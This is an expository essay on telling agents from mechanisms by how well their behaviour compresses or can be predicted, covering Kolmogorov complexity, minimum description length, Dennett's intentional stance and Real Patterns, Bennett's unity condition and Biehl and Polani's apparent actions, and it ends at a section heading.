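# Identifying agents by how well their behaviour can be compressed or predicted

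## What it means to compress or predict behaviour

Philosophers use "agent" to mean a system that acts in pursuit of goals. Most people can easily tell that a human or a fox is an agent and that a stone or a river is not, but stating the rule they use is much harder, because physics describes the fox as a mechanism too. Several researchers have therefore proposed judging a system by its behaviour alone. An observer records the system's outputs in order, along with its inputs where they are visible. The observer then checks whether this behaviour record compresses, meaning that some description of it is shorter than the record itself, or whether attributing a goal to the system predicts the record better, or more briefly, than describing a mechanism.

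Researchers still disagree about whether compressibility or predictability in a record of behaviour is enough to show that a system is an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines attempts to infer goals from behaviour and attempts to find them in a system's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Another worry about the behavioural approach is that many predictable things have no goals.

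Five cases illustrate the worry. Gravity and a few numbers completely fix the path of a falling stone. Newton's physics gives this parabola directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves it unexplained, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices*. A particle in Brownian motion is knocked about at random by the molecules of a liquid. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, use it as a case where the observer can neither foresee the next move nor find much of a pattern. A thermostat, which turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. A robot that turns at walls seems to be avoiding them, yet one rule about what lies directly in front of it covers everything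 it does. The mechanism of a chess engine, a program that picks strong moves, may be a long list of numerical weights, while "it is trying to win" takes one line. Orseau and colleagues make this last observation about AlphaGo, a program that plays go. They take the stone, the thermostat and the game-playing computer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

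### Why a good predictor is a short code

Compression here is lossless, meaning that the record must be exactly recoverable from its short description. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a predictor, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next event given the events so far. They can then agree on a code that gives likely events short codewords. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter and about 10 bits for one in a thousand.

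The formula comes from a limit on how short codewords can be. For the receiver to know where each codeword ends, no codeword may be the beginning of another. A codeword of ℓ bits therefore rules out every other bit string that starts with it, a fraction 2^−ℓ of all strings, and these fractions cannot add up to more than 1. Probabilities have the same limit, so every set of probabilities corresponds to a set of codeword lengths, and vice versa.

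Codewords have whole numbers of bits, and rounding up at every event would waste a lot of space on a long record. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by coding the record as a whole. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, go through the steps. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into pieces, one for each possible event, with widths in proportion to the probabilities. It keeps the piece for the event that occurred, divides that piece in the same way, and so on. In their example the predictor gives the letter A a probability of 0.45, so an A leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. The letter I then has probability 0.6, and coding it leaves the piece from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last event the width of the interval equals the probability of the whole record, and writing down a number inside it takes about −log₂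 of that width. The receiver runs the same predictor and retraces the divisions. A record x₁ … xₙ costs

Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) bits,

give or take a bit or two. How well the method compresses then depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes for language models.

Conversely, any compressor can be used as a predictor. Delétang and colleagues do this with gzip, a common file-compression program. If appending "left" to a record makes the compressed file one bit longer and appending "right" makes it three bits longer, gzip in effect gives "left" four times the probability of "right".

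### A thousand moves

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, each up, down, left or right. Recording them at two bits per move takes 2,000 bits. If the robot repeats the same loop (up, right, down, left), a description needs only the order of the four moves, an instruction to repeat them and the total number of moves. In a suitable language, that description can fit in a few dozen bits.

Now suppose the robot is less predictable. At each step, an observer's predictor gives one favoured move a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other three. The favoured move is right in 900 of 1,000 steps. Encoding a move takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, when the prediction is right and −log₂ 0.0333, or 4.907 bits, when it is wrong. The total is 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 4.907 ≈ 627.5, which rounds up to 628 bits, and the 100 misses account for nearly four fifths of it.

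If the robot draws every move at random, an observer can do no better than give each direction a probability of one quarter, and the record again takes 2,000 bits. The confident predictor would be right about 250 times and wrong about 750 times, so its "compressed" record would take about 3,700 bits. Delétang and colleagues found the same effect with real data. They trained a small neural network only on Wikipedia text. It compressed a larger sample of Wikipedia to 17 percent of its original size but expanded image data to 216 percent.

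The robot that goes round in circles has by far the shortest description in this group, and it is the one that nobody would call purposeful.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The figure of a few dozen bits for circling depended on "a suitable language". We can make that phrase exact by choosing a universal computer, one that can run any program, as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on that machine and then halts. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*).

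Many systems also have inputs, and for these the useful quantity is the conditional complexity K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. The thermostat's switching may look irregular when the weather is irregular, but a one-line program can reproduce every switch from the temperature readings.

K depends on the kind of record. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full. The third falls between these and has about four times as many 0s as 1s. No rule fixes its next bit, but a code can use the imbalance to shorten the sequence by more than a quarter, to about 7,200 bits.

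Sequences of coin tosses almost never compress, because there are fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than 2^(n−k) programs are shorter than n − k bits, so these programs can produce less than a 2^−k share of all strings of length n. If the robot drew its 1,000 moves at random, the chance that any program could save more than ten bits is below one in a thousand. Good compression is therefore strong evidence that a record did not come from fair random draws, but it does not show what produced the record.

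The reverse inference, from finding no pattern to there being none, is much weaker. The digits of π look random, yet a short program prints them for ever. An observer who finds no pattern may have missed one, and no general method can rule this out, because K is uncomputable. Suppose that a program could compute K. A search program could then take a number m, use K to check strings in order until it found one with a complexity of at least m, and print that string. The search program has a fixed length c, and supplying m takes about 2 log₂ m bits. The printed string therefore has a description of about c + 2 log₂ m bits, which for large m is less than m and so contradicts its complexity of at least m.

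One can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs up to a certain length for a certain time, keeping the shortest that has printed x, and then allowing more time. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, proves that these estimates fall to the true value and that no procedure can decide, in general, whether they have reached it. In practice, researchers use the size of the data after compression with gzip or a similar compressor. Vitányi defends this on the assumption that natural data contain mostly the sort of regularity that a good compressor finds, and no hidden patterns like the digits of π. This assumption seems reasonable for stones and particles, but it is weaker for a system that conceals its pattern, for example by encrypting what it sends.

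Running time does not count towards K either. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is quite short, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move.

### Changing the reference machine

The invariance theorem limits how much K can depend on the choice of language. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every string x. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this using a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. Putting this compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. So the LISP complexity of x exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, and the same argument works in the other direction.

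Vitányi adds that the theorem holds for what he calls "optimal" universal machines but fails for some odd ones. For example, a machine that accepts only programs written twice in a row can still compute anything computable, but it doubles the length of every program, so no constant bounds the difference.

In practice, the size of C matters most for short records. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a million-bit record, but it is far longer than a fifty-bit one. Vitányi objects on similar grounds to a popular way of estimating the complexity of very short strings. The estimates are below about 20 bits, while he estimates that the hidden constant in the theorem behind them is much larger than 100. Descriptions of goals and simple mechanisms are also short strings, so their lengths can depend heavily on the language. A language with a built-in instruction for "reach this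 state" makes descriptions of goals shorter, and one with a built-in "if blocked, turn" does the same for mechanisms.

### Paying for the hypothesis

Most behaviour is neither a perfect loop nor pure noise, so a good description of it usually has a regular part and a remainder. A two-part code writes the two separately. First comes a hypothesis H, at a cost of L(H) bits, and then the data D with the help of that hypothesis, at a cost of L(D|H). In the version Grünwald presents first, the minimum description length principle, or MDL, tells the observer to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total

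L(H) + L(D|H).

When H gives probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), the same code length as before.

Grünwald illustrates this with a table of the heights from which someone dropped a stone or other object and the times it took to land. One can shorten the table by keeping the heights but replacing the times with the coefficients of the second-degree polynomial that expresses Newton's law, plus the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. A higher-degree polynomial could pass through every point exactly and leave no deviations, but it would need about as many coefficients as there are points, so it would not shorten the description.

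The same accounting limits how long the rule behind the predictor can be for the robot with 628 bits of moves. The predictor saves 1,372 bits on the raw record, so the rule that generates its favoured moves must take fewer than 1,372 bits to state for there to be a net saving. Good predictors can fail this test badly. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its size. When they counted the model as well, at two bytes per parameter, the total came to 1,409 percent.

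The main weakness is that L(H), the length of the hypothesis, depends on the code. Grünwald concedes that it can be very large in one code and quite small in another, which risks making the procedure arbitrary. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) surveys more refined methods that replace the prior probability with a more general "luckiness function", but a statistician still has to choose that function.

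*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) starts from Bayes's rule, which makes the probability of a hypothesis H given data D proportional to P(D|H) × P(H). Taking negative logarithms turns this product into the sum −log₂ P(D|H) − log₂ P(H). If the prior probability of H is 2^−L(H), where L(H) is the length of its description in bits, the hypothesis with the shortest two-part description is also the most probable one. Under this prior, a hypothesis that is one bit simpler is twice as probable before any data come in.

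They also show that the data part can go wrong if it is measured by K(D|H), the length of the shortest program that prints the data given the hypothesis, instead of by −log₂ P(D|H). Suppose a coin lands heads n times in a row. Under the hypothesis of a fair coin, −log₂ P(D|H) is n bits, which is long enough to show that the hypothesis is poor. But the shortest program that prints n heads needs only about log₂ n bits under any hypothesis about the coin, so K(D|H) can rate a fair coin and a biased one equally. The same would apply to goals. Unless the encoder has to use the predictions that follow from a goal, a silly goal can score well because the encoder can compress the behaviour without it.

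### Solomonoff's mixture

MDL picks a single hypothesis, which does not always give the best prediction. In another example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the observer thinks the first value is twice as likely as the second. The best single hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3, but the best prediction is 4/9, the average of the two values weighted by their probabilities.

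Solomonoff averaged over everything. His mixture takes every predictor q that some program can compute, weights it by 2 to the power of minus its program length ℓ(q), and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · q(x).

Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi (2019) observe in *A theory of incremental compression* that each extra bit in an explanation halves its weight. Long explanations therefore remain in the mixture but contribute little. Since the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, the code length −log₂ S(x) is never more than −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q). If a 40-bit program predicts the circling robot without error, the mixture codes the robot's entire record in at most 40 bits, however long the record is. The mixture is an uncomputable ideal that practical tests approximate with a small set of candidate predictors.

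### What the observer already knows

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, whereas the code lengths so far are for particular records. It is the expected value of −log₂ p, which is the average number of bits per outcome in the ideal code. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) restates a theorem of Cover, Gács and Gray that, for a distribution a program can compute, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of an outcome equals the entropy to within a constant.

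Conditional entropy measures the average uncertainty about the next observation that remains once the observer's present information is on the table. If Y is the next observation and X is what the observer has now, then

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x).

Predictability depends on the observer as well as on the system. An observer who immediately forgets each of the circling robot's moves sees every direction a quarter of the time and has 2 bits of uncertainty about each move, but remembering just the last move removes that uncertainty. If the moves are random, memory doesn't help and the uncertainty stays at 2 bits. Biehl and Polani give the example of a ball in flight. Its present position isn't enough to predict where it will be next, but its present and previous positions together give its momentum, and therefore the rest of its path.

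Biehl and Polani calculate the probabilities from frequencies in the record. If an observer's memory is so detailed that no situation occurs twice, each situation has exactly one successor in the record, and the estimate is zero even for Brownian motion.

### Policies, environments and utility functions

None of these quantities involves a goal. To include goals, Orseau and colleagues describe a system that receives an observation and returns an action at every time step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of observations and actions. An environment gives the probability of each observation after each history. A utility function represents a goal by assigning every history a number between 0 and 1. For chess, it might assign 1 to any history that ends in a win and 0 to all others. The value of a policy is its expected total utility over time, with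 each step counting for less than the one before by a constant factor. The best policy always takes an action with the highest value.

An observer can't predict behaviour from a utility function alone. To get from "the robot is heading for its charger" to a probability for the next move, the observer also needs a model of the environment, to work out where each move leads, and an assumption about how reliably the robot picks the best one. Orseau and colleagues assume that the system takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. If ε is 0.1 and each step offers four directions, one of which is best, the best move gets probability 0.9 and each of the others gets 0.033. This is the same predictor as in the thousand-move example. If it is right 900 times, the record takes 628 bits, plus the bits needed to state the goal and the observer's other assumptions.

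A rule such as "turn right at walls, with a slip one time in ten" could reach the same 628 bits without any goal. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when it is described this way, as a direct mapping from inputs to outputs.

### Raw length, or a rival description

An observer can compare a description of behaviour with the raw record or with a competing description. Biehl and Polani use the raw record, measuring compressibility by subtracting the length of its gzip file from the length of the record, both in bits. By such a measure, if the record is 2,000 bits long, endless circling scores close to 2,000 and random movement about zero. The calculation doesn't involve goals, so linking compressibility to purpose requires a separate argument.

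Orseau and colleagues instead compare explanations by goals with explanations by mechanisms. In terms of the two-part code, the observer compares L(goal) + L(record | goal) with L(mechanism) + L(record | mechanism), and the smaller total wins. Orseau and colleagues average over many goals and many mechanisms, following Solomonoff. The stone's regularity no longer counts in favour of a goal, since Newton's law accounts for it at least as well. The thermostat is harder to classify because both descriptions predict the same switching. The record terms therefore cancel, leaving only the difference between L(goal) and L(mechanism), which is a few bits at most and can be reversed by a change of reference machine. Watching the thermostat for longer does not help, because the two descriptions keep making the same predictions.

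## Dennett's argument that useful prediction makes goals real

Orseau and colleagues contrast goals with mechanisms, building on a distinction of Dennett's. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do and calls them stances.

An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, whatever is acting on it, and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone using the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the observer has to go back to physics. Dennett had written ten years earlier, in *Intentional Systems*,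 that in general only the physical stance can predict malfunctions, but that people seldom use it on computers, which have too many critical variables.

Under the intentional stance, the observer first works out what a rational agent with the system's situation and purpose ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. The observer then works out what the system ought to want, starting for people with things like survival, food and comfort. The prediction is that the system will do whatever furthers those wants, given those beliefs. For example, the observer predicts that a chess computer will not take a knight if it believes it would lose a rook by doing so. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that assumption as the evidence requires.

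Dennett claims that all there is to having beliefs and desires is being "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He calls such a system an intentional system, a term he used again in the title of a later handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). The observer chooses whether to take the stance, but how well it predicts the system's behaviour is an objective fact.

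### The lectern, the thermostat and the Martians

This definition seems to include everything, a problem Dennett raises himself using the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would rationally stay put, which is what it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because this prediction adds nothing. Everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same reasoning excludes the falling stone.

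Dennett counts even a thermostat as having beliefs and desires, though as an extreme case. One might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and with fewer desires. But the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it ties its "beliefs" to heat. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people and some knowledge of geography, and having it buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes its internal states more definitely about the temperature of this room. He sees no point at which real beliefs suddenly appear.

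If the thermostat counts only because some people cannot follow its wiring, the same might be true of humans. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of particles. From their point of view, humans might have no beliefs. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when dialling to order 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not see the real pattern, which is that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

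The reply is only partly convincing. The Martians lose no predictions by ignoring beliefs, and they could presumably calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger. But they would lack a short way to say what all those cases have in common, because "ways of ordering 500 shares" has no brief definition in terms of particles. The argument therefore depends on the length of descriptions, the subject of Dennett's later paper.

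### The bar-code frames

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. He contrasts a centre of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both are abstract points, but only the centre of gravity is worth taking seriously, because physicists can use it. Dennett turns to data compression for a test that separates useful abstractions from useless ones.

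Dennett prints six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so a frame without noise would show five black bars. His program then adds varying amounts of random noise to the frames. In frame D the bars are almost perfect, A and C have 25 percent noise, and F looks like pure static.

Dennett calls the dot-by-dot description of a frame its bit map, and sending it takes 900 bits, one for each dot. For frame D, one can instead send "ten black followed by ten white, etc." with a list of the dots that break the rule, which is much shorter. Dennett says a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He rules out simply naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because a naming system that covered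 every possible 900-dot frame would need names of up to 900 bits.

Dennett does not calculate the lengths. If 25 percent noise means that each dot has a one-in-four chance of being the wrong colour, the lengths are as follows, not counting the description of the bar-code rule.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits to list each wrong dot by number | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
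| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

A list of exceptions needs about ten bits for each one, since there are 900 positions to choose from, so it saves nothing once noise reaches about 10 percent. For frames A and C, the list Dennett describes would be two and a half times as long as the bit map. The bars in those frames are real by his definition only because a better code exists, which assigns probability 0.75 to each dot's expected colour. That code saves only 170 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule. Anyone can still see the bars at a glance, so how obvious a pattern looks is a poor guide to how much it compresses.

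Frame F has 50 percent noise, and at that level no code can shorten its description. Dennett's program printed bars there too, but he refuses to say that the pattern is present and merely indiscernible, because a pattern must be something an observer could in principle recognise. He leaves open which observer. If someone rewrote frame B as a string of hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, people would have great difficulty telling it from a random string, but creatures with other senses might spot the pattern at once.

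Dennett then relaxes the requirement of exact copying. Sometimes people care about every wrong dot, sometimes only about how many there are, and sometimes they ignore the noise altogether. "Bar code with 25% noise" describes both A and C, although their wrong dots differ. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness compresses extremely well if the aim is to reproduce a signal's statistics rather than the signal itself. For example, one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. By this looser standard, "a random walk with steps of this average size" is a very good description of a Brownian particle, whose exact path hardly compresses at all. Whether the particle has a real pattern therefore depends on what the observer wants to keep.

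### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett moves from patterns of dots to goals using the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game is played on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next step depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is; if three are on, it will be on; otherwise it will be off. An observer who knows the current state of the grid can use this rule to predict every later state.

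Larger shapes soon emerge. A "glider" is a group of five cells that re-forms a little further along the diagonal every four steps. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters is much faster than working cell by cell, but the predictions are only usually right, because stray debris can break either shape.

Conway's grid can also hold a universal computer built out of such parts. Dennett quotes an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a version that also reproduces itself. If this computer played chess against itself, an observer who knew how its cells represent the pieces could work out White's best move and predict the pattern of gliders for that move, without tracking individual cells. Dennett calls the saving in computation "stupendous", since the alternative is to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

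However, Dennett defines patterns such as the bars by the length of an exact description, while his best case for goals involves a quick, rough prediction of a few selected facts. The rule of Life and the starting grid already describe every later state exactly, however long the game goes on, and talk of chess does little to shorten that description. Thinking in terms of chess lets the observer predict with less computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores, and without knowing the starting grid. A chess position takes about 240 bits to write down, compared with 10¹³ for the grid, but the observer predicts only the moves and gets some of them wrong.

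### Two observers, two patterns

Observers can also disagree about what counts as noise. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for only 5 percent error. Brown says his pattern is more real, but Jones answers that he is getting just as rich with far less work.

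Counting bits would settle part of this dispute. If Jones is wrong 25 percent of the time, he needs about 0.81 bits per dot to correct his errors, and Brown needs about 0.29. Over 900 dots Brown saves about 470 bits, so his description is shorter if his extra rules take fewer bits than that to state. But Jones also counts the effort of calculation, and Dennett thinks he is entitled to. In Dennett's view, how complicated a pattern one should use depends on how dangerous errors are and what resources one has for avoiding them.

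In Dennett's second example, Brown and Jones interpret the same person, Ella, by attributing slightly different beliefs and desires to her. Their predictions mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Suppose that over 1,000 predictions both are right 900 times, both are wrong 40 times, and each alone is right on 30 of the remaining 60. Each is then right 930 times and wrong 70 times. If Ella does kill herself, Jones can treat this as one of his 70 misses, just as Brown did when she ordered the steak and not the lobster. Dennett concludes that two different patterns can be equally real, and that no deeper fact need decide which one gives Ella's actual beliefs.

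Dennett doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable. An interpretation can fail, for instance, when its defender needs an ever longer story to explain away its wrong predictions. Astrology also fails, because people have got rich not by betting on its patterns "but only by selling the patterns to others". But the example shows that even a long record of successful predictions might not be enough to identify a single goal from a system's behaviour.

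### Testing the premises

Dennett's argument comes to this:

1. A pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient description of the data than the bit map.
2. For some systems, attributing goals gives such a description of their behaviour.
3. So the goals of those systems are real, in the sense in which patterns are real.

One objection to making compression a test of reality comes from eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist and that neuroscience will eventually replace talk of them. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, develops the objection on behalf of Paul Churchland, the view's best-known defender. On this view, a short description leaves things out, and what counts as noise depends on what someone knows, because there is no noise in matter itself. A complete description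 of the particles takes longer to give but cannot depart from the facts, and the convenience of a shorter one is no reason to believe in anything beyond the particles.

Champagne answers that no science works by storing every observation. Astronomers use Newton's laws to compress the recorded positions of the planets. If compression disqualified beliefs, it would disqualify orbits too. This seems right as a defence of compression in general, but it gives goals no special support, because astronomers can compress the planets' positions without attributing goals to them.

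The lectern example shows that the first premise is easy to satisfy. The description "it wants to stay where it is" compresses a record of the lectern standing still for 1,000 steps well. Dennett had excluded the lectern in 1981 by comparing the goal with what everyone already knew, but the 1991 definition compares the description with the bit map. Under that definition, the lectern's desire would describe a real pattern.

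Champagne reports a stricter definition from the philosopher Don Ross. Ross requires a pattern to support predictions about further cases, from some physically possible point of view. The description must be shorter than the bit map and must also let an observer track something they could not track without it. The lectern's desire fails that last condition, because an observer can track everything the lectern does without attributing a desire to it.

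A description of a system can also look simpler than it is if the interpretation it relies on isn't counted. To see the Life machine as a chess player, an observer needs a scheme for matching clumps of cells to chess pieces. With a long enough scheme, one could read a chess game into the molecules of a stone. In a passage quoted in Geometry Matters, Tyler Millhouse therefore proposes a stricter criterion inspired by Dennett's. The more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. On this view, an interpretation is well founded if a short program can compute it from the system's physical states. The program's length depends on the choice of reference machine, though Millhouse thinks different choices agree closely enough for practical purposes. This is less reassuring for very short schemes, such as reading a thermostat's switch as "too cold", because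 the constant in the invariance theorem matters most for them.

Millhouse also notes that different algorithms can give the same outputs for the same inputs, so predicting outputs cannot tell them apart. One could add more data, such as how long each calculation takes, but Dennett never says how rich the data must be to support a conclusion about what exists. Two chess engines, for example, might choose identical moves by quite different methods. The goal of winning would fit both equally well, so the difference in methods is no reason to deny that they have this goal, but it does limit what we can learn from the goal about how each engine works.

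There is also a gap between the second premise and the conclusion. If goal talk compresses a system's behaviour, that behaviour has a pattern. To conclude that the system has a goal, we must assume that having a goal is nothing more than showing such a pattern. *True Believers* makes this claim, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejects it. He holds that beliefs are real only if a matching structure exists in the brain. On his view, an orderly process there produces the pattern and accidents blur it, much as Dennett's program printed clean bars and then added noise.

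Dennett answers with three more frames. He made the first by scattering dots around five evenly spaced lines, most densely at the lines. He then ran a program that repeatedly picked a strip three dots high and gave all three the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step in the process had contained any. This shows that a clear pattern can arise without an equally clear structure behind it, so Fodor's explanation isn't the only one available, but it doesn't show that the pattern is all people mean by a goal. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (2025) suggests a more modest reading, in which people learn by extracting compressible patterns from what they sense, and the everyday picture of the world represents a structure in those sensory data.

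### Bennett's unity condition

The lectern example showed that a description in terms of goals has to outperform a stronger alternative than the bit map. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a way to choose that alternative. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asks why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its wants when a chemical explanation is deeper and more precise. Dennett often writes as if the choice needed no justification, or as if ignorance of the chemistry were enough. Bennett thinks there is a better answer, which he calls the unity condition. Under this condition, explaining movements by wants is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

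Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Bennett sees no reason to say that it wants food, because one kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement. Another animal might stalk, dig or wait, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. No single stimulus or movement is common to every case. The situations share only that the animal can do something to get food, and the movements share only that they tend to get it, so one cannot describe the animal's behaviour as a whole without mentioning food.

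Bennett adjusts the condition to allow for animals' mistakes. The situation need only resemble, as far as the animal can perceive, one in which food is available, and the movement must be one that would probably get food if it were available. An animal that snaps at a piece of bark because it looks like a fly therefore still fits the pattern.

The condition classifies the recurring cases sensibly. The thermostat fails because it has one kind of input and one kind of response, and Bennett says the condition would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". The robot that turns at walls fails for the same reason. A chess engine passes, because the positions in which it gives up a rook may have no visible feature in common except that doing so helps it to win. Dennett's improved thermostat, which buys fuel and checks for draughts, presumably passes too, so he and Bennett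 disagree mainly about the simplest systems.

Bennett's condition can be read as comparing the length of a description that uses the goal with the length of the shortest description of the mechanism. The goal can shorten the description if the mechanism is a long list of unrelated triggers and responses, but not if the mechanism already takes only one line. The weak point is the notion of a single kind of stimulus. Bennett means things like a particular smell or a patch in the visual field, but a language with a word for "position in which a rook sacrifice wins" would turn the engine's behaviour into one stimulus and one response. His condition therefore depends on a choice of vocabulary, much as Kolmogorov complexity depends on a reference machine. He also treats the condition as a matter of degree and sets no threshold.

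### How much compression, and against what?

Dennett doesn't set a threshold either. The closest he comes is a remark in *Real Patterns* that in chess the intentional stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves. If a player always chose from the remaining tenth, each move would take log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits to record. This saves some 130 bits over a game of 40 moves, barely enough to offset the bits needed to state the goal and a way of finding good moves. Over a thousand games it saves more than 130,000 bits, so whether the goal gives a shorter description can depend on how long the observer watches.

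The result depends even more on which description the goal is compared with. Suppose that there are 30 legal moves in each position and the goal narrows them to three, which leaves about 1.6 bits of uncertainty per move. A copy of the engine's program would leave none, but it might take up a megabyte, or eight million bits. The goal gives the shorter total at first, but after about five million moves the remaining uncertainty adds up to more bits than the program. The goal does worse against an exact mechanism as the record gets longer, even though the engine and its purpose stay the same.

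Dennett accepts that a sufficiently detailed description will always predict more of the noise, but he replies that it may be too cumbersome to use, depending on who is using it. Someone across the board cannot run a megabyte of code in their head, while Nozick's Martians could do so easily. He treats the choice between a simple, error-prone pattern and a complicated, accurate one as practical, and says that evolution and culture have mostly determined which we use. He therefore gives no rule for comparing the two, such as the prior probabilities that Orseau and colleagues later assigned to goals and mechanisms. For the same reason, he gives no guarantee that a goal that has been useful for prediction so far will remain useful in new situations.

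## Compressibility of the record as a sign of goals

In a two-page proposal, Biehl and Polani ask which sequences of observations would look to a passive observer as if an agent had produced them. Their calculation leaves goals out, so Dennett's open question of how much a goal has to compress a record, and relative to what, does not arise. They set aside what causes the sequence and what makes something a single agent. Biehl later approached the second question by treating entities as patterns within a larger process.

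### Two occasions that look the same

The observer receives a sequence S of sensor values s₁, …, s_T. At each step t the observer also has a memory state mₜ, which might be empty, hold the last few observations or contain a whole theory of physics. Biehl and Polani say that an apparent action occurs when the observer is in the same situation twice and different things happen next. In symbols, there are times r and t with

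(sᵣ, mᵣ) = (sₜ, mₜ) but (sᵣ₊₁, mᵣ₊₁) ≠ (sₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁).

Nothing the observer saw or remembered distinguished the two occasions, so the observer suspects that a hidden mechanism caused the difference. Biehl and Polani assume that the observer interprets every sign of a hidden mechanism as an action. They want to capture the idea that an agent makes things happen, while other objects only have things happen to them.

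One measure of how much apparent action a record contains is H(S′|S,M), the conditional entropy of the next observation S′ given the present observation S and memory M.

In the record ABACABAC…, an observer without memory can use only the current letter to predict the next one. After a B or a C, the next letter is always A, so there is no uncertainty. After an A, the next letter is B half the time and C the other half, so the uncertainty is one bit. Half of the letters are As, a quarter are Bs and a quarter are Cs, so the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 = 0.5 bits of apparent action per step.

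Suppose the observer also remembers the previous letter. An A that follows a C leads to B, and an A that follows a B leads to C, so every situation now has one successor and the apparent action falls to zero. The record has not changed. This fits Biehl and Polani's aim of measuring how things appear to a particular observer, but it means that one extra letter of memory can make an apparent agent look like a mechanism.

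The definition doesn't quite match the formula, because it also counts a difference in the observer's next memory state, whereas the entropy covers only the next observation. A motionless stone therefore meets the definition of an apparent action if the observer's memory sometimes fades for unrelated reasons, even though the stone's entropy is zero. The formula seems better.

### A particle, a ball and a thief

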